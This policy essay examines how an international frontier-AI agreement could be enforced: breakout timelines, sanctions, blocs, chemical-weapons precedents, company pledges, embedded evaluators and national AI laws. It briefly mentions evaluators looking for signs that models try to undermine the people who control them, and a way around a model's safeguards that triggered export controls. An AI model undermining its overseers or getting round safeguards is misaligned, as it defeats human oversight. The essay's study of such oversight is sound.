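Trying these steps in order seems natural but takes time. Suppose a country allows five days for an explanation, two weeks for an inspection and 30 days for suspended benefits to change the other government's mind, then needs two months to restart. That takes 3.6 months in total. With a catch-up time of 12 months, inspectors would have to find the breach within 8.4 months. By month 18 of the pause, they would have only 3.5 months. Governments could save time by preparing to restart during the inspection, but the preparations might themselves look like a breach.

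Sanctions are generally too slow to stop a breakout, because a project that already has its chips doesn't need new ones for several months. Going by Gan's figures, a ban might add little delay. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity from the beginning lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, while halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. Stopping leaks and thefts from the leader's laboratories would therefore delay the follower more than many sanctions would.

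Sanctions could still deter a breach. Suppose we extend Gan's game slightly, in a way the paper does not, so that a country caught in time also incurs a penalty of 0.5, a third of what each country gains from cooperating. The critical window falls from 6.89 to 5.4 months, which helps about as much as matched safety research. If the penalty also applies to a country that has already broken out successfully, the window falls to 1.7 months. The difference is large because most breakouts in the game succeed. But a country that has broken out successfully is also the one best able to ignore sanctions.

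An agreement can withdraw benefits faster after a breach if the withdrawal doesn't need a vote. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 lifted UN sanctions but let any of the other main parties start a 30-day countdown, after which the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, which limited their effect. An AI agreement could use the same design to suspend chip sales, shared research or access to a joint data centre.

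Penalties are a poor answer to a state that can't comply. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and offered money to close the factories, and Russia closed them by the end of 2000. The combination worked, but it took five years, which would be far too slow a response to a breakout. The same approach may suit smaller failures, such as a member losing track of some of its chips.

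All of these responses are harder to use against the United States. China can withhold rare earths, and the EU can restrict access to its market, but few governments could sustain a long economic conflict with Washington. If the United States cheated while in the lead, China's main remaining option might be to resume its own development from behind.

### Reassuring a rival that complies

A threat works only if the other side believes that complying will keep it safe. If Beijing expected the United States to dominate China eventually, whatever China did, it would have little reason to keep an agreement. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how Washington could show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy other states' sovereignty, even if it could.

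They find this difficult because a leader's present behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with much more power. Its intentions or its president could change. Some costly gestures also fail to distinguish honest governments from dishonest ones. An aggressive government, for example, would willingly spend as much money as an honest one to demonstrate good faith, because it would gain even more from avoiding a preventive attack. Public promises are better evidence because breaking them damages a state's reputation, but a state with overwhelming power may no longer need a good reputation.

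Patell and Guest see more promise in collateral that a state gets back only if it behaves. The United States could place a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A bloc could host them, which would let it respond faster than it could with sanctions. However, a country with far better AI might care little about losing chips that are valuable today, and it might be able to take them back by force.

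Changes to American institutions would be less dramatic and easier to begin. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, including a covert one. The requirement would need careful wording, because one earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, which might not cover a brief attack by AI-controlled weapons. The Defense Department could also share more information with Congress about secret weapons programmes that use AI. Reporting to Congress would make it harder for one president to change course alone, though it would not by itself reassure Beijing.

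None of this would satisfy a government that was certain the United States would gain complete dominance and use it. Patell and Guest think most governments would be much less sure on both points, so several modest measures together might make a preventive war look worse than waiting. This seems right, and such measures working is easier to imagine under an agreement that keeps the two countries' capabilities fairly close.

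Two other proposals aim to reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making American AI development more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. Greater resilience conflicts with MAIM, which relies on each side's projects remaining vulnerable. It is safer if the main danger is a hasty attack, but makes the problem worse if the main danger is a project that nobody else can stop. Under an agreement with good inspections, governments could protect their existing systems while leaving any new training run visible.

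### What a bloc can deliver

Regional blocs have few means of sabotage and no frontier models to resume a race with. They can withdraw benefits, and how quickly they do so depends on who has to agree.

The EU can impose tariffs and restrict access to public contracts by a qualified majority. In April 2025 it voted to answer American tariffs with its own, with only Hungary opposed. But it suspended them almost immediately and accepted a trade deal that July, partly because the members with the most to lose from a trade war preferred to settle. So even when no single country can block a response, the members most exposed to retaliation can weaken it.

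EU sanctions require unanimity. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a ban on Russian oil. Hungary held out until it won an exemption for pipeline oil, and the ban on seaborne oil took effect only in December, seven months after the proposal. That is slightly longer than the critical window in Gan's example. The sanctions also came up for renewal every six months, which gave each member regular opportunities to demand concessions.

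The EU's strongest response to a breach of an AI agreement would be to stop ASML from supplying the violator, but the Dutch government would make that decision. Although the EU has common rules on exporting sensitive technology, national governments issue the licences. The Netherlands would bear much of the loss, and a fund to compensate it would have to be set up before the breach.

ASEAN's need for consensus makes collective sanctions very unlikely. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, it excluded the country's military ruler from its summits but did not impose economic penalties. Its members could still individually refuse to rent computing power to a violator, though the violator would need only one member willing to rent to it.

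The African Union regularly suspends members after coups, but stronger measures can divide a bloc. After the 2023 coup in Niger, the West African bloc ECOWAS closed borders, froze assets and threatened to use force. Mali and Burkina Faso, which also had military governments, sided with Niger. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024, and all three countries left the bloc in January 2025.

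These cases suggest that a bloc's unity tends to fail when one member bears most of the burden, when a member is close to the violator, or when the response needs repeated votes. A bloc joining a frontier AI agreement could adopt its response when it joins, name the evidence that would trigger it, and have it go ahead unless members vote to stop it. Members would then have to argue about the burden before anyone had broken the rules. They might still refuse to carry out the response, as Russia and China did with the sanctions on Iran, but a violator could no longer count on a single friendly government to block it.

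## Binding companies that are not parties

A treaty that forbids a training run applies to a developer only through the state where the developer works. The government signs the treaty, and the legislature turns it into duties for companies. An agency then issues licences and sends inspectors, and courts punish companies that disobey. Any of these steps can fail, even if the government signed in good faith.

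### What a state owes for its companies

Under general international law, a state is responsible for company conduct that it directs or controls, and sometimes for failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm to other states. It is not responsible for everything a company on its territory does, so a government could claim that a forbidden training run was a private company's crime and that the government had kept its own promise.

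A treaty can prevent a state from disclaiming responsibility for its companies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. This was a compromise with the Soviet Union, which had wanted to keep private companies out of space. Under the treaty, SpaceX needs American licences to launch its rockets, and if a rocket damages property abroad, the other country can claim against the United States. An AI agreement could use nearly the same wording.

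At the domestic level, Belfield suggests starting with duties that companies can meet quickly and tightening them over time. Owners of large data centres would first report their sites and big foreign customers, then send auditors anonymised usage reports, and eventually admit inspectors. A company that refused could not accumulate the chips for a frontier training run, which would be a heavier penalty than most fines.

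Developers would also have to secure their models, since a state cannot keep a promise about a model that thieves have copied. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, roughly the level needed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

### How the chemical weapons treaty reaches companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent because private companies own most of the plants it covers and use them to make ordinary products. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Each member state must forbid everyone on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the state itself to do. It must also make violations a crime, including for its citizens abroad, and set up a national authority to deal with the inspectors.

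The duties of a company depend on what it makes and how much:

| Chemicals | Example | Company must declare above | Inspectors may visit above | Notice of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |
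| Most other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |

An American company sends its declaration to the Commerce Department, and the government passes it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW chooses which plants to visit, and American officials accompany its inspectors. If the owner refuses entry, the officials can ask a judge for a warrant, and the owner risks a civil penalty of up to $25,000. Anyone who makes a chemical weapon can be sentenced to life in prison.

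In a normal year the OPCW inspects about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection. That averages one visit per site about every twenty years, although the OPCW inspects the riskier plants much more often.

Chemical companies helped to design these rules. Their trade associations advised the negotiators, and several governments held trial inspections at working plants before the text was final. As a result, the rules protect trade secrets. A state can reject an inspector by name in advance. For the most sensitive visits, the convention allows a plant to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. The inspectors' instruments can run in a "blind" mode that shows only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so inspectors can learn whether the plant is making a precursor of nerve gas without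 learning the recipe for its new pesticide.

American companies also had a commercial reason to support the treaty. Members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members from 2000, and the main American trade association warned that staying out could put $600 million of exports a year at risk. A frontier developer would have less to gain from an AI treaty, because the treaty would limit something close to what the developer sells.

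| Chemical convention | Possible AI equivalent | What makes AI harder |
|---|---|---|
| Declare production above a given tonnage | Declare chips and training runs above a given size | Developers need less compute each year for the same result |
| Test only for listed chemicals | Report only whether a model passes agreed tests | Nobody has an agreed list of dangerous abilities |
| Cover equipment and log off computers | Let inspectors read sealed meters but not code | The computers are what the inspectors came to check |
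| A national authority escorts the inspectors | The same | No American agency yet has this job |

The convention also shows how long the domestic steps can take. The United States ratified in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law binding companies until October 1998, and the companies did not file their declarations until 2000. The United States was therefore in breach of the treaty for three years, even though its chemical industry supported it. Domestic law also does little when the state itself is the violator. Syria joined in 2013, but its forces used sarin again in 2017.

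### Do the developers answer to states?

All this assumes that a state can make its developers obey. The political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned that in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), arguing that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical powers, with a kind of sovereignty over the digital world that governments could not easily take back. One of his examples was Facebook and Twitter cutting off Trump in January 2021, while he was still president. Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, later argued in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) that AI companies should have a place in the negotiations. Stephen Walt replied to the first essay in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). He pointed out that companies have no armies or territory, and that their staff and buildings are always inside some state's jurisdiction.

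The best test so far came on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the company received an export control order that day covering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards. It thought the problem was minor and did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it complied and switched off both models for every customer.

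The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos from 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without an order, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

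On this evidence Walt is closer to right, at least about a company and its home government. The US government stopped a leading product within hours, without a new law, and the company complied while publicly disagreeing. Export control law also exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review, so companies have difficulty resisting them.

Still, two details support Bremmer. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government seems to have learned of the weakness from another company, which CNN identified as Amazon. It then worked with Anthropic itself to analyse the model. A government that relies on companies for technical knowledge may not know which orders to give, even when it has the power to give them.

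The order restricted foreigners' access, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its American staff had to stop developing either model. The episode is therefore good evidence that Washington can block a release, but much weaker evidence that it could enforce a limit on training.

The companies also have financial influence. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all American venture capital. Half was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, but a smaller state, or a foreign one whose hospitals and banks run on American models, might be more cautious about confronting the companies. Bremmer's thesis probably describes those relationships better than the one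 between Anthropic and Washington.

### What became of the companies' promises

Developers have made several safety promises voluntarily. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each framework would define an intolerable level of risk, and the developer would not build or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025, none of them from Zhipu, the only Chinese developer among the original sixteen. The companies set their own thresholds, and the summit gave nobody the power to object to them.

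Anthropic had gone further in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But it also shows that a pledge a company can rewrite is weakest when competition is close, which is when a pause would matter most.

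In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it has an interest in the subject. The letter does not oblige its signatories to do anything.

Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps: external evaluators inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

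The two companies carried out that pledge differently. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began receiving "employee-like access" in October and will publish its findings. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in November. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it gives them access to "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the people who control them.

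Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the scheme falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right, because the company defines the assessors' access project by project, which is not the access an employee has. But OpenAI did usefully agree that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers may at least find out if the company withholds something important.

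Anthropic's arrangements have a different weakness. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. But Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation.

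The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, covers more companies. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promises controls that monitor its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding".

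The first deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, but none of these measures limits what they may train.

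| Promise | Position in early December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Twelve of 20 companies had published frameworks by March 2025 | Nobody directly |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Dropped in February 2026 | Only Anthropic could |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | A request to the US government | Nobody |
| Evaluators with an employee's access, September 2026 | Under way at Anthropic; narrower at OpenAI | The companies, under pressure from evaluators who may publish |
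| White House Accord, September 2026 | First deadline on 31 December | Nobody directly |

A company that is not a party to an agreement may still be bound indirectly. American consumer law lets the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general sue companies that deceive the public, and a safety promise can be deceptive if the company does not keep it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing OpenAI over safety statements he calls deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes and take the profits from its risky practices. The suit also treats the company's conduct as a public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on any promise. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major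 lab has identified.

No court has ruled on these claims. If Bonta wins, voluntary promises will be more useful to a foreign government, but a company can reduce its risk by promising less.

### The laws an agreement could build on

| Law | Which developers | Main duties | Enforcer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with general-purpose models on the EU market; stricter duties normally start at 10²⁵ FLOP | Test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents, secure the model | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
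| California's SB 53 | Those that train above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same companies | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could sway opinion | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies; they can suspend the service |

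The European law is the strongest of these on paper. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the largest fine would be $600 million. But the law applies to models on the European market, so a developer can avoid much of it by not offering its models there. In 2025, Meta's licence for Llama 4 did not allow European companies to use the versions that handle images.

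California's law is weaker, but unusually, it lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Even if this law had applied to Anthropic's pledge to pause, Anthropic could have removed the pledge just as it did.

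Chinese regulators look mainly at a service's output. Under an official standard, developers should test with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, many of them political, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. A model should also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. This gives Beijing a working licence system with experienced staff, which Washington lacks.

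A company can easily satisfy one of these systems and fail another:

- **A model trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP** would normally face the stricter European duties but fall below California's threshold.
- **Kimi K2 Thinking**, at an estimated 4×10²⁴ FLOP, falls below both, although the Commission can choose to regulate a smaller model if it is capable enough. In China its public service would need a filing whatever the FLOP.
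- **DeepSeek** could offer its chatbot legally in China in January 2025, when Italy's privacy regulator blocked it for failing to explain what it did with users' data.
- **A therapy chatbot** from a developer that meets every Californian duty could still be illegal in Illinois, which banned AI therapy in August 2025. That law deals with a use of AI and sets no limit on training.

Laws can also conflict outright. If the order against Anthropic had come in August instead of June, the Commission might have demanded access to Fable to test it. Anthropic would then have had to either break American law by letting a European official use the model or risk a European fine by refusing. An agreement on frontier AI should therefore exempt official testers from export controls.

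### Companies that slow down together

Amodei's second step, coordination across the industry, could be illegal. American and European competition law both forbid rivals to agree to limit output or technical development, and a joint pause closely resembles such an agreement. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition, after an engineers' association argued that it had banned competitive bidding because low-priced work would endanger the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

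Companies have some legal ways to cooperate. American law protects joint appeals to government, which covers the July letter. A collusion claim also requires proof of an agreement. Two developers that each held back because they expected the other to do the same, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would probably not be liable unless they had discussed it. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims, as the first Trump administration did for medical supplies in 2020.

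A treaty would remove most of the difficulty. If Congress or the EU limited training by law, developers would follow the same rule without needing an agreement with each other. Until then, a slowdown among American companies needs at least the US government's consent, and one that includes Chinese companies would need the consent of several governments.

### Lobbying over the rules

Developers can also change the law before it binds them. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After heavy industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers cut those figures to $1 million and $3 million and bring the text closer to California's law.

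AI companies are divided in their lobbying. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who want light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. This division helps foreign negotiators because a treaty that some large developers support has a better chance in the US Senate, as the chemical weapons treaty did with the chemical industry's support. It also gives them a reason to ask for detailed commitments, since a government can keep a vague promise by passing a law that its companies have lobbied to make ineffective.

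### Chinese developers and the state

Chinese companies have less room to resist. In November 2020, after Ant Group's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised regulators in a speech, they stopped the company's share sale two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have been the largest in history. The following April, regulators fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). Large companies have Communist Party committees, and a 2017 law requires every organisation to assist with intelligence work. A Chinese developer ordered to stop training could hardly campaign against the order in public, let alone challenge it in court.

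Not every Chinese developer does what Beijing wants. The government depends on these companies for growth and for a place at the frontier of AI, and provincial governments protect the ones that pay local taxes. Officials often leave an industry alone for years before they act, as they did with Ant Group. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance close to the government, but there are no penalties for breaking them.

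Beijing can probably bind its developers more quickly than Washington can, but outsiders will find it harder to confirm that it has done so. American lawsuits reveal a good deal about both companies and agencies. A private instruction from a Chinese ministry might be as effective as a published rule, but a rival cannot read it or know when the ministry withdraws it. A negotiator should therefore ask for a published rule with published penalties, even if Chinese officials say they do not need one.

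### Weights that nobody can recall

Washington could switch off Fable because the model ran on servers Anthropic controlled. It could not switch off an openly released model this way, and American export rules mostly do not cover software that anyone can download freely. The European power to make a company recall its model would not apply to copies people had already downloaded either.

Changing a published model also takes little compute compared with building one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2 Thinking, that threshold is about 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP. A company could retrain the model extensively, and even remove its safeguards, while staying below it.

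An agreement can therefore control open models only before their release. States could require developers to test these models on the assumption that users will strip out the safeguards, since some will. They could also ask hosting sites to remove a model that fails later tests, which would slow its spread but not end it. And they could monitor the large data centres that run models for many customers. These rules would mostly affect Chinese developers, because they publish most of their best models. Beijing may see the rules as an attack on those developers' business, so it might accept them more readily if American companies also had to test models they use only in-house.

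### Checking a state's promise against its law

A negotiator can ask the following questions to find out whether a government's promise binds its developers, and should ask for the text of the law each time.

1. **Does a law already forbid companies to do what the treaty forbids?** If not, the promise should take effect only when the law does. The American delay over chemical declarations lasted three years.
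2. **Does the law cover training and in-house use?** The Chinese filing rules and much of the EU's Act apply only once a model reaches the public or the market.
3. **Which companies fall outside it?** Compute thresholds miss efficient models, and revenue thresholds miss start-ups. Military contractors may have an exemption of their own.
4. **Can an agency stop a company at once?** The June order shows that Washington can do this for foreign access. A fine two years later would not stop a training run.
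5. **Does the agency have its own experts?** If it learns of problems only from developers, it will miss the ones they hide or fail to notice.
6. **Would the penalty change a large company's decision?** A million dollars would not. The loss of chips or of a market might.
7. **Can the company rewrite the duty?** A framework that its author may amend is a statement of present policy.
8. **Who can weaken the rule, and how quickly?** A president can withdraw an order in a day, while a statute needs a majority in the legislature.
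9. **Can developers move the work?** The law should follow them to foreign subsidiaries and rented data centres, as the chemical convention follows citizens abroad.
10. **What happens to weights that are already public?** The honest answer is usually "nothing", and the rest of the agreement should allow for it.
11. **Has the state ever enforced the rule against a company it needed?** One such case is better evidence than any of the other answers.
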